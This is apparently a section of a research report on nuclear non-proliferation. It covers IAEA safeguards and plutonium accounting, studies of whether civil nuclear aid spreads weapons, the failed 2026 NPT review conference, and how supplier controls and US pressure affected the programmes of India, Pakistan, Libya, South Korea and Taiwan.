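Lyman takes the 246-kilogram figure from a 1990 paper by a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The IAEA's glossary still listed the same 1 per cent error in 2022. Weekly stocktaking would solve the problem in theory, but stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. The alternative, estimating the plutonium inside the equipment while it runs, depends on less accurate instruments. Setting a lower threshold would catch more thefts but also cause more false alarms, and Kuperman and colleagues note that operators who hear too many alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

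Large discrepancies in plutonium accounting have occurred at working plants. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai had failed to account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. The operator said most of it was residue stuck in equipment, and spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment to bring the figure below 10 kilograms. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing some 190 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed cell. The first sign of trouble came from the accounting system, about eight months after the leak began.

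Nobody has shown that anyone stole plutonium in either case. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, is also a long-standing critic of reprocessing. The problem is confined to very few places, because Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that reprocesses fuel. But accounting alone cannot make a large reprocessing plant safe to share, so suppliers have a good reason to treat these plants differently from reactors, whose fuel can be counted.

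### Iraq

Iraq got around the system without removing any material from the accounts. It had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, where they checked the fuel for the reactors it had bought from France and the Soviet Union and found it in order. After Israel bombed the larger French reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors didn't visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

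One of Iraq's methods used giant magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The Manhattan Project had used the same method, but most specialists regarded it as obsolete and few exporters were watching for the parts. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to divert its own safeguarded reactor fuel and rush to build a single bomb. It had not built one when war began in January 1991.

The Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq only because the country had lost a war. The inspectors uncovered and destroyed the programme. In the same decade, the IAEA discovered that North Korea and Romania had secretly separated plutonium.

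The older safeguards were good at checking whether a country's declaration was correct but poor at checking whether it was complete, so a government could hide a secret plant by not declaring it. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to fix this. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but the rest needed new consent from each country. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement for obtaining that consent, the Additional Protocol.

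A country that accepts the protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up traces of enriched uranium. If they find no sign of hidden nuclear work, the IAEA can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion in 1999.

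The protocol is voluntary, and Asterisk counts 140 countries where it is in force. A government planning to cheat has a reason to refuse it, although refusing attracts suspicion. Countries that get a clean finding may receive fewer checks at their declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues think this reduction is unwise because it assumes that inspectors would find any secret plant that could process diverted material. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol does not guarantee that they would.

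### Does sharing spread the bomb?

Iraq's scientists had learned a good deal from its civil programme, which raises the question of whether Atoms for Peace did more to spread nuclear weapons than to contain them. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civil nuclear cooperation makes countries more likely both to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. This was true even of seemingly innocent help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that civil aid makes a weapons programme cheaper, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to start one.

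The evidence is a record of nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) assembled more than 2,000, signed between 1950 and 2000. Agreements are easy to count, but some led to very little. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because a government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to sign up for reactors and training.

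Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in "Correspondence" (2010), published in the same journal. Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb*, published that year, focuses on "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help in building enrichment and reprocessing plants. Countries that received it were more likely to acquire the bomb. France, for instance, helped Israel build the reactor and reprocessing plant at Dimona. The finding is hardly surprising, but it suggests a workable rule of sharing reactors while withholding the plants that make fissile material.

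In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the NPT, because such aid is part of what the treaty offers countries in return for not seeking them.

Miller looked instead at countries that were building or running power reactors. From 1945 to 2009, 28 of them never pursued the bomb. Of those that did, only five started their energy programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began work on power reactors after starting their weapons programmes. Only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and scholars disagree about whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

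Miller then compared how likely countries with and without nuclear power reactors were to start a weapons programme in any given year from 1954 to 2000. The chance was 0.17 per cent with a working reactor and 0.25 per cent without one. Counting reactors under construction reversed the result, to 0.51 per cent with a reactor and 0.20 per cent without. That difference was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Miller found no significant link in further tests that adjusted for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries.

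These percentages are based on about 15 programme starts. Only one was in a country with a working power reactor, and four were in countries with a reactor either working or under construction. Reclassifying one or two countries could change the results, and Miller calls the classification of Iran "questionable at best". With so few cases, failing to find a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none.

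The percentages are less persuasive than Miller's explanation for the result, which is that nuclear power programmes attract monitoring and make sanctions more damaging. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government caught seeking a bomb could therefore lose the fuel for its power stations.

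The two findings conflict less than they seem to. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Iraq and Libya, signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They may have gained skills without the scrutiny and dependence that come with a full energy programme. If so, providing training and research reactors with few lasting ties, as Atoms for Peace did at first, is the riskiest kind of sharing apart from sensitive assistance.

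### Does the treaty restrain its members?

Fuhrmann's later work with Yonatan Lupu is more favorable to governance. In 2016 they estimated that NPT members were about a sixth as likely as comparable non-members to pursue the bomb in a given year, which suggests that the treaty's limits work even if the aid it promises carries risks. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow also judges the non-proliferation regime a surprising success.

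In 2015, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the regime was less a bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states than collusion between the superpowers. In their account, each superpower feared that the other's allies would get the bomb, so each agreed to restrain its own allies, using threats as well as rewards. The treaty and its inspections helped the superpowers see who was complying.

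If this is right, the statistical comparison may count the effects of superpower pressure as effects of the treaty. Researchers can adjust for alliances, but they can't adjust for private threats because datasets don't record them.

The collusion account fits West Germany and the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe well. Sweden and Switzerland are harder to explain this way, since both explored nuclear weapons and gave the idea up without belonging to either alliance. The treaty could still matter under this account, because even a superpower needs to know what its allies are building, and a government is more likely to accept limits if it can see that its neighbours have accepted them too. The treaty probably restrained some governments, but less than the sixfold difference implies.

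### The 2026 review conference

Members review the treaty roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, when the United States objected to plans for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. They failed for a third time in a row on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York.

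Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the 2026 NPT Review Conference's failure to adopt a final document mainly to the conflict over Iran. The final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on this reference. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never submitted the draft for adoption. The United States then proposed keeping the section on improving the review process, but Russia and China opposed this.

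Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states did cooperate to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Earlier versions had mentioned a successor to New START and promises not to use nuclear weapons first, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons also disappeared, apparently because Russia objected. Moscow, which had helped keep its allies from getting the bomb during the Cold War, seems in 2026 to have protected a partner from criticism for having built one.

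The treaty remains in force. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and a failed conference does not release them from their obligations. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed document, and no wave of withdrawals followed. The more serious danger may come from the alliances that supported the treaty. The Belfer Center report names American allies and partners as the countries most likely, apart from Iran, to seek the bomb next. Politicians and experts in Poland, Germany and South Korea have begun to discuss alternatives to American protection, though there is no public evidence that any of the three has decided to build a weapon.

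## India and Pakistan: how far supplier controls slowed two weapons programmes

India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they broke no treaty by building nuclear weapons. Supplier controls were the main outside restraint on both programmes. India bought most of what it needed before the suppliers had agreed on any rules, and Pakistan did most of its buying while the rules were still incomplete.

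### Canada's reactor and India's test

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, was good at making suppliers compete. France agreed in 1951 to work with India on a research reactor. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) describes how India let British officials learn enough about the French deal to worry about losing out. In 1955 Britain supplied the design for a better reactor and gave India more control over it. That summer, while American officials were arranging another reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow and left them unsure what the Soviets had offered.

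India's most important acquisition was CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied as aid. The United States provided the heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The 1956 deal predated the IAEA and required India to promise peaceful use but not to allow inspections. An American firm then helped design a reprocessing plant at Trombay, apparently without needing an export licence. India produced its first plutonium in 1964, the year China tested a bomb.

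On 18 May 1974 India set off a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was less odd then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had studied using nuclear explosives to dig canals and reservoirs. Gheorghe cites minutes from 1950 as evidence that Indian leaders understood that the same device could destroy a city. India maintained that it had kept its promise, but Canada disagreed, having warned India in 1971 that it would treat any explosion as a breach.

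### A suppliers' club with a rule missing

The idea of calling the suppliers together came up on 31 July 1974, when Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, met his planning staff. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses the British archives to trace what followed. The existing Zangger Committee was unsuitable because France would not join a body tied to the NPT, so the United States invited France, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to a separate group.

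The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed fairly quickly on a trigger list of its own and on conditions of sale. A buyer had to promise not to use the items in any explosive, guard them properly, accept IAEA safeguards on them and get permission before passing them on. The buyer could not use a supplied plant to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the seller's consent. The sellers also promised "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Fifteen governments published these guidelines in 1978.

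The suppliers could not agree on "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer would have to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors, including those it had built itself. Before the group's meeting in September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven members supported such a rule and that two more would follow if France did. France refused because it considered any link to the NPT discriminatory and did not want a COCOM for nuclear trade.

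Britain suggested a compromise it called "contamination", under which any plant that handled inspected material would become subject to inspection. The Americans doubted that this would work. They hoped the French might dislike it enough to accept something in between, but the French did not accept this either.

The members also left general industrial goods off the list, although they knew that some were useful for making nuclear weapons. The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, because the governments that wanted full-scope safeguards saw no way to overcome France's opposition. It met again after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and in the early 1990s it adopted rules on both full-scope safeguards and industrial goods with nuclear uses.

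### What the cut-off cost India

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976. Canadian engineers had been helping India build a power station in Rajasthan. The first reactor was already running, but it broke down repeatedly without Canadian parts and advice, and India eventually ran it at about half power. Indian engineers finished the second reactor themselves, and it entered service in 1981, several years late.

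In 1963 the United States promised to supply fuel for thirty years to a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries without full-scope safeguards, and American shipments to Tarapur stopped in the early 1980s. France supplied the fuel instead, followed later by China and Russia. Tarapur never had to close, so the main effect of this part of the embargo was that the United States lost a customer.

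The shortage of uranium did more damage. Indian ore is poor, and no major supplier would sell India uranium for its home-built reactors. In 2008–09 India's nuclear power stations produced only about half the electricity they could have. Imports resumed soon afterwards, and by 2011–12 the stations were producing almost 80 per cent of their potential output. Slow mining at home was partly responsible for the shortage, but the embargo probably caused much of the difference.

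Bhabha had forecast that India would have 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. In 2008 it had about 4,100 megawatts from 17 reactors. South Korea, which bought freely from abroad, started its first power reactor nine years after India did, and by 2008 it had more than 17,000 megawatts from 20 reactors. South Korea was also much richer by then, so the embargo does not explain the whole gap.

The cut-off hurt India's power stations far more than its weapons programme, because the help that mattered for weapons had already arrived. Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor, which India ran until 2010. Dhruva, a larger reactor that the country built itself, started up in 1985 and became the main source of plutonium for India's bombs.

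### Learning to do without

Goswami argues that a country like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by building up its own industry, and some evidence supports this. India copied the Canadian reactor design and then improved it, raising output from about 220 megawatts in its standard model to 540 and 700 in later versions. After 1974, France would not deliver the highly enriched fuel it had promised for an experimental reactor at Kalpakkam, so Indian scientists developed an unusual fuel from uranium and plutonium carbides. The reactor started in 1985.

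The embargo was only partly responsible for India's self-sufficiency, however. Bhabha had wanted a self-sufficient industry since the 1950s, and India began building its first reactor without a foreign contractor in 1971, three years before the test. The resulting industry was competent, but it was small and developed late. The embargo worked as a punishment for about thirty years, but it made India less dependent on the suppliers. A common warning about restricting chip exports to China is that it will have the same effect.

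India did not become fully self-sufficient either. *Trick of the Trade* (2020), by C4ADS, an American research group that studies illicit trade, examines foreign procurement for both countries' programmes, including for Indian plants outside safeguards. Some of India's supply chain ran through members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

### The tests and sanctions of 1998

India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan announced six tests on 28 and 30 May. As American law required, President Clinton imposed sanctions, ending most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries. The United States and its allies also held up World Bank loans that were not for basic needs, and Japan suspended new aid.

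The sanctions soon began to weaken. In July Congress exempted credit for food exports, just in time for American farmers to bid for a Pakistani wheat order. India raised $4.2 billion that summer by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, and its economy kept growing. Pakistan was much more exposed because it depended on the International Monetary Fund, and it came close to default, but neither country gave up its weapons. President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

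Both governments announced that they would stop testing, but they gave up little by doing so because they had just carried out the tests they wanted.

### The waiver of 2008

In July 2005 Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to restore civil nuclear trade. India would separate its civil and military nuclear industries and put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had or was building under IAEA safeguards. It would also sign an Additional Protocol and continue its pause in testing. In return the United States would change its law and ask the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. The group works by consensus, and several small members held out before it agreed in September 2008.

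Supporters argued that India would never disarm, so it was better to have most of its reactors under inspection than to continue an embargo that mainly reduced its electricity supply. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that eight power reactors would remain outside inspection. They also objected to the example set by letting India keep the bomb and still get nuclear trade, when other countries had given up the bomb to get it. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that the exemption broke the link the group had made in the 1990s between its own rules and the NPT.

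Because India had been denied nuclear supplies for thirty-four years, the United States could bargain by offering to restore them. India accepted inspections it had long resisted, partly because it was short of uranium. But the deal did not limit India's weapons, which were the original reason for withholding uranium.

The exemption also divided the suppliers. Hibbs (2017) observes that the group kept strategic rivalry out of its decisions for about twenty years but has struggled to do so since the 1990s. The United States and Russia supported India's bid to become a member. China opposed it, favoured Pakistan, and kept selling Pakistan reactors, although the group's rules forbid such sales to countries outside the NPT.

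### Khan and the control lists

Pakistan began its weapons programme in January 1972, a few weeks after India defeated it in a war that turned East Pakistan into Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, its new leader, had said years earlier that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. According to Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, Pakistan decided to speed up the work in 1975 and again in 1977.

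Pakistan first planned to use plutonium and ordered a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed France to cancel the sale, and France withdrew in 1978. Pakistan had no reactor of its own for making weapons plutonium until the Khushab reactor started up in 1998, so supplier pressure blocked the plutonium route for about twenty years.

By 1978, however, Pakistan had made good progress on the other route, uranium enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked since 1972 for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco, the enrichment company owned by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He went home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of which companies made the parts. In 1976 he took charge of Pakistan's enrichment project. A Dutch court convicted him of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict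 because he had not received a proper summons.

The control lists covered equipment made specially for nuclear use, while much of what Pakistan wanted was ordinary industrial goods that companies could sell legally. Stewart shows that British officials knew about these purchases as early as 1976, but they had no working forum for warning other suppliers and agreeing on a response. Arranging controls item by item took several years. President Carter's administration gave priority to stopping the French plant, so it focused mainly on plutonium while Pakistan was buying what it needed to enrich uranium.

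Pakistan produced weapons-grade uranium in 1983, by Khan's account, which most scholars accept. Western controls could not have prevented the help it also received from China, which gave it a tested bomb design and, according to Khan, enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. China did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004.

### Aid stopped, restored and stopped again

Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that barred most aid to countries importing enrichment or reprocessing technology outside full safeguards. Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under these laws in April 1979. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for sending arms to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the ban, and he offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. Cross and Smith complained in *The Reagan Administration's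 Nonproliferation Nonpolicy* that competition with the Soviet Union had turned the spread of nuclear weapons into "a side issue".

A 1985 law made US aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so every year through 1989. Bush declined in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and aid stopped again.

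By then Pakistan had been able to deliver a bomb by aircraft for several years. The United States had suspended its sanctions for almost the whole time Pakistan was producing its first weapons material and turning it into bombs. Pakistan's case is therefore little evidence of whether steady economic pressure would have worked, but it suggests that a supplier with other uses for the target country will not keep the pressure up.

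Koch, however, finds that Pakistan slowed its programme in 1989. Its civilian and military leaders had agreed that they already had enough to deter an attack, and they may also have wanted to reassure Washington.

### The network starts selling

Khan's network sold centrifuge technology as well as buying it, supplying designs and parts to Iran from about 1987, to North Korea in the 1990s and to Libya from 1997. North Korea already had its own source of plutonium, so centrifuges offered it a second route to the bomb.

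Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Gheorghe reports that many experts doubt Khan acted alone, because the Pakistani government had itself shown interest in exporting centrifuges.

The sales point to a drawback of incomplete denial, whoever approved them. A country that has got round the controls owns the technology and has little loyalty to the suppliers that refused to sell it. Gaps in the control lists of the 1970s helped three more programmes, in countries that could not have bought the same equipment openly.

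### Libya: equipment without engineers

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but tried for decades to get a bomb. In the 1980s a foreign engineer spent about ten years there without producing a working centrifuge. Muammar Qaddafi's government then turned to Khan's network, which sold it complete centrifuges, parts for many more, and documents describing a Chinese bomb design.

In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its programme in December and let inspectors in. They found much of the equipment still in its packing. The largest set of centrifuges Libya had connected contained nine machines, and no uranium had ever gone through them.

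The interception prevents a clean test, because some of Libya's order had not arrived and Libya might have done better with a few more years. Even so, Pakistan made weapons-grade uranium about seven years after Khan came home, starting from stolen drawings and whatever parts it could buy. Pakistan had run a research reactor since 1965 and had trained many scientists and engineers. Libya had money and had ordered nearly everything it needed, but it had few people who could assemble the machines and keep them running.

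Poor management may also have mattered. *Nuclear Decisions* (Koch, 2023) summarises an argument by the political scientist Jacques Hymans that leaders who face no institutional restraint tend to meddle in their scientists' work, which rewards shortcuts and false reports. Qaddafi's Libya fits that description well.

### Can any country build centrifuges?

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks governments have greatly overrated supplier controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all countries can build the basic gas centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or controlled goods, because ordinary engineering has improved everywhere while the technology has stayed the same. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, so a government could build one in secret. Kemp concludes that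 policy should concentrate on why countries want the bomb.

The evidence is a history of 21 centrifuge programmes. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, the research drew on conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and on once-secret American and British government studies. The main finding, according to Nextgov's *Expert*, is that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with technical and human resources that many developing countries could now match. Kemp believes the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

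*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* states that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges at home and relied on buying abroad. Countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely create their programmes alone, according to the summary of a Carnegie Endowment event (2010) at which Matthew Kroenig and the weapons analyst David Albright spoke about such suppliers.

Kemp can answer that a government in a hurry will buy whatever is for sale, so its purchases don't prove it had no alternative. Pakistan's experience can't settle whether it had one, because Khan's project took place when, on Kemp's account, the barrier was coming down. India is slightly better evidence for Kemp because it developed centrifuges without stealing a complete design and built a plant near Mysore, but the work took many years and India still bought some of the equipment abroad.

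Kemp acknowledges that the argument applies only to countries able to run a research programme, which Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not do. Kemp thinks export controls make this weakness worse. Kemp would also keep controls on advanced centrifuges and other ways of making weapons material. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reaches a similar practical conclusion, that controls are a temporary hurdle but still keep the best machines out of reach.

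Supplier controls are also worth keeping because they can help expose a secret programme, even if they do little to delay it. Britain learned about Pakistan's project in the 1970s by noticing what it was buying, and Western governments exposed Libya's by following a ship. Buying abroad carries a risk of discovery that a country avoids if it works entirely at home. If Kemp is right about what countries can now do alone, losing that warning may matter more than losing the delay.

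### Does the market decide?

Gheorghe gives supplier controls much more credit, arguing that the spread of the bomb depends mainly on how freely a buyer can play sellers off against one another. A buyer who invites bids from four of ten possible suppliers can choose among 210 combinations. Sellers who fear losing the contract will cut the price, offer a more capable plant or ask fewer questions about its use. Great powers can stop this by forming a cartel with common rules. This is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several are intense rivals.

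To test the theory, Gheorghe identified the supplier of every research reactor, power reactor, enrichment plant and reprocessing plant between 1939 and 2014, about 1,700 facilities. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, when competition was intense. Two more acquired them from 1975 to 1990, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group began work. Only North Korea has acquired them since, and South Africa dismantled its weapons in the same period.

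Romania illustrates the theory. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government wanted at least the option of a bomb, and from the 1960s it bargained with Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and the United States for reactors and other equipment. Canada agreed to sell it five power reactors. In 1978 France sold it shielded chambers for separating plutonium, on easier terms than an American firm had offered. The suppliers then tightened their conditions, and Romania could not get the help it needed to turn its laboratory into a full-scale plant.

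India fits this account very well, while Pakistan fits only in part. The theory predicts the cancellation of the French plant, yet Pakistan went on to make its bomb in the years when the cartel was supposed to be strong. Gheorghe's figures cover sales of whole facilities but not of components, so they leave out the trade that mattered most to Pakistan's programme, which built its centrifuges largely from components.

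Gheorghe calls the early group "highly effective" and quotes Hibbs that the superpowers ran it together continuously throughout the Cold War. But according to Stewart's history, it held no meetings in the last thirteen years of that period. The two accounts may be compatible, since members could follow the published guidelines without meeting, and sales of large plants are much easier to refuse than sales of machine parts. In that case, though, it was the guidelines and American pressure on individual sellers that restricted supply, and the cartel as an organisation did rather little.

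Gheorghe treats Iran and North Korea as evidence that the group was effective, because they had to turn to Pakistan, which was outside it. That reading is hard to prove wrong, because it counts the group as effective whether a country fails to get the technology or gets it from someone else. The theory does make one prediction that could turn out false: renewed rivalry among the United States, Russia and China will sharply increase the number of nuclear states. No country has joined the existing nine since Gheorghe made the prediction in 2019.

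### What delay does to a government

*Frustration and Delay* (2019), by the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, argues that export controls have secondary effects on the leaders in charge of a programme. When parts arrive late or not at all, costs rise and results come later. The leaders who approved the programme may then lose patience with it, or a successor may find it easy to cancel, even if the controls could never have stopped the engineers.

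Koch draws evidence from when governments sped up, slowed or ended their nuclear weapons programmes. About two dozen governments have decided at some point to pursue the bomb, and after the early Cold War few raced to build it. Security threats alone do not explain the changes of pace. India, for example, slowed its programme markedly in the mid- to late 1970s, even though China and Pakistan were both making progress on theirs.

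India's pause came just after Canada and the United States began to withdraw their help, which fits the theory that supplier controls caused it. But Indira Gandhi, who had ordered the 1974 test, was absorbed in a domestic crisis and lost power in 1977, and her successor, Morarji Desai, opposed nuclear weapons on principle. Supplier pressure probably gave Indian leaders another reason to wait, but it is unlikely to have been the main one, and they did not go on to abandon the programme.

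Pakistan fits Koch's argument less well. Its leaders accelerated the programme in 1975 and again in 1977, while foreign pressure was growing, and when they lost the French plant they turned to enrichment. The country had recently lost the territory where half its people lived in a war with India, which had since tested a nuclear device. Frustration seems to work on governments that have doubts about the bomb or value something else more, and Pakistan's government in the 1970s did neither.

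## South Korea and Taiwan: programmes stopped by a protector's threats

In the 1970s, South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons, and they had about as much reason to want them as Pakistan did. North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, and the government in Beijing claimed Taiwan. But South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States for protection, reactors, fuel and loans. American officials threatened to withdraw some of this help, and neither country built a bomb.

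### The French plant

President Park Chung-hee's doubts about American protection grew in 1970, when the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park started a secret weapons project soon afterwards. By late 1974 American officials had learned that South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). They had also heard that Park had told Korean journalists to expect atomic bombs by 1977.

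Korean officials described the plant as a training laboratory, too small to matter for weapons. The Americans replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous running, enough for about three Nagasaki bombs. The Korean ambassador conceded that this point was "devastating".

Before confronting Park's government, the United States secured the cooperation of the other suppliers. A French official said there was little money in reprocessing sales, and that France would accept a cancellation if the manufacturer recovered its costs. Canada, embarrassed by its part in India's test, pressed South Korea to ratify the NPT as a condition of buying Canadian reactors, and South Korea did so in April 1975. Canada also obtained a veto over reprocessing the fuel from those reactors, and South Korea accepted that the United States had a similar veto over fuel from American ones.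 The plant would therefore have had very little fuel it could lawfully process.

South Korea still refused to cancel in September 1975 and again in October. Its officials asked why the United States was singling them out when Japan was buying a much larger plant from France and had not yet ratified the NPT.

In November two senior State Department officials, Habib and Lord (1975), recommended in *Korean Reprocessing* that Kissinger next warn South Korea that it would lose $249 million in American credits for Kori-2, its second nuclear power reactor. He would also warn that the United States would refuse permission to reprocess American fuel, and that future nuclear cooperation between the governments would be in doubt. They ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, stopping all private nuclear trade, or threatening the security relationship.

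The last of these limits was somewhat blurred in practice. Habib and Lord wanted South Korea to be told that cancelling the plant was important for "sustaining our overall bilateral relationship". In December the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Korean officials whether they were prepared to jeopardise their partnership with the United States in security as well as in nuclear energy. They would have understood, without being told, that American troops might leave.

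In return, the United States offered more help with nuclear technology that was of little use for weapons, including training and the manufacture of low-enriched fuel. It would also support a reprocessing plant shared by several countries, provided it was outside the Korean peninsula. Sneider had wanted to concede more, asking Park only for a delay of two or three years and acknowledging that South Korea might want a weapons option later. Habib and Lord rejected this because it would seem to condone a Korean bomb.

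On 14 January 1976 the deputy prime minister told Sneider that the government had come a long way towards reversing its position but still wanted assurances of what the United States would do for it, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). South Korea ended its talks with France that month. Park suspended the wider weapons programme in December, according to a CIA report summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

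*Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* reports that some historians think Park's government was willing to give up the programme in exchange for concessions, and delayed its decision to get better terms. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, argues that countries often use the ability to make fissile material as a bargaining chip, and that the United States should be prepared to compensate allies for giving up their nuclear ambitions. In 1975 the State Department's science bureau thought Park might not have firmly decided to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies were convinced that he had a weapons programme, but could not tell whether its goal was a bomb or the ability to make one at short notice. If Park wanted only that ability, the American threats stopped a less determined effort than the usual account implies.

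South Korean scientists did not stop entirely. In 2004 the government admitted that, without telling the IAEA, they had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

### Taiwan's promises

Taiwan was harder to stop. It had bought a Canadian research reactor of the type that produced the plutonium for India's test. The CIA estimated in 1972 that this reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. President Nixon had visited Beijing that February, and Taiwan's leaders had begun to wonder how long American support would last.

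*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents three confrontations in three years. In September 1976 the United States, which had already warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, demanded that Taiwan do no reprocessing at all. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop, but within months American officials learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

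In early 1977 American experts visited the institute and concluded that much of its work was more useful for explosives than for power stations. An inspector, probably from the IAEA, also found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that no safeguards covered. The United States then made much broader demands. It wanted Taiwan to suspend operation of the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States, give up enrichment and reprocessing, and avoid any other work the Americans judged relevant to a bomb. Chiang gave in by April. The institute closed its laboratory for separating plutonium and shut down the reactor, telling most of its staff that this was routine maintenance.

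The third confrontation came in 1978, when a visiting American team suspected that a military institute was secretly working on enrichment. Congress had just passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which allowed the president to cut off nuclear exports to a country that broke its safeguards or its agreement with the United States. Chiang complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", then promised it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

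Taiwan kept its access to American power reactors and fuel. The United States also let the research reactor restart under tighter conditions and planned to convert it to a fuel less suited to making plutonium. But it did not offer Taiwan a stronger security guarantee. It recognised the government in Beijing on 1 January 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed a year later. At a defence symposium that month, a senior Taiwanese official argued for nuclear weapons, saying that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

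Taiwan resumed its nuclear weapons work in the 1980s. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons in three to six months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. That was how long the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. The institute also began building a secret plant to separate plutonium.

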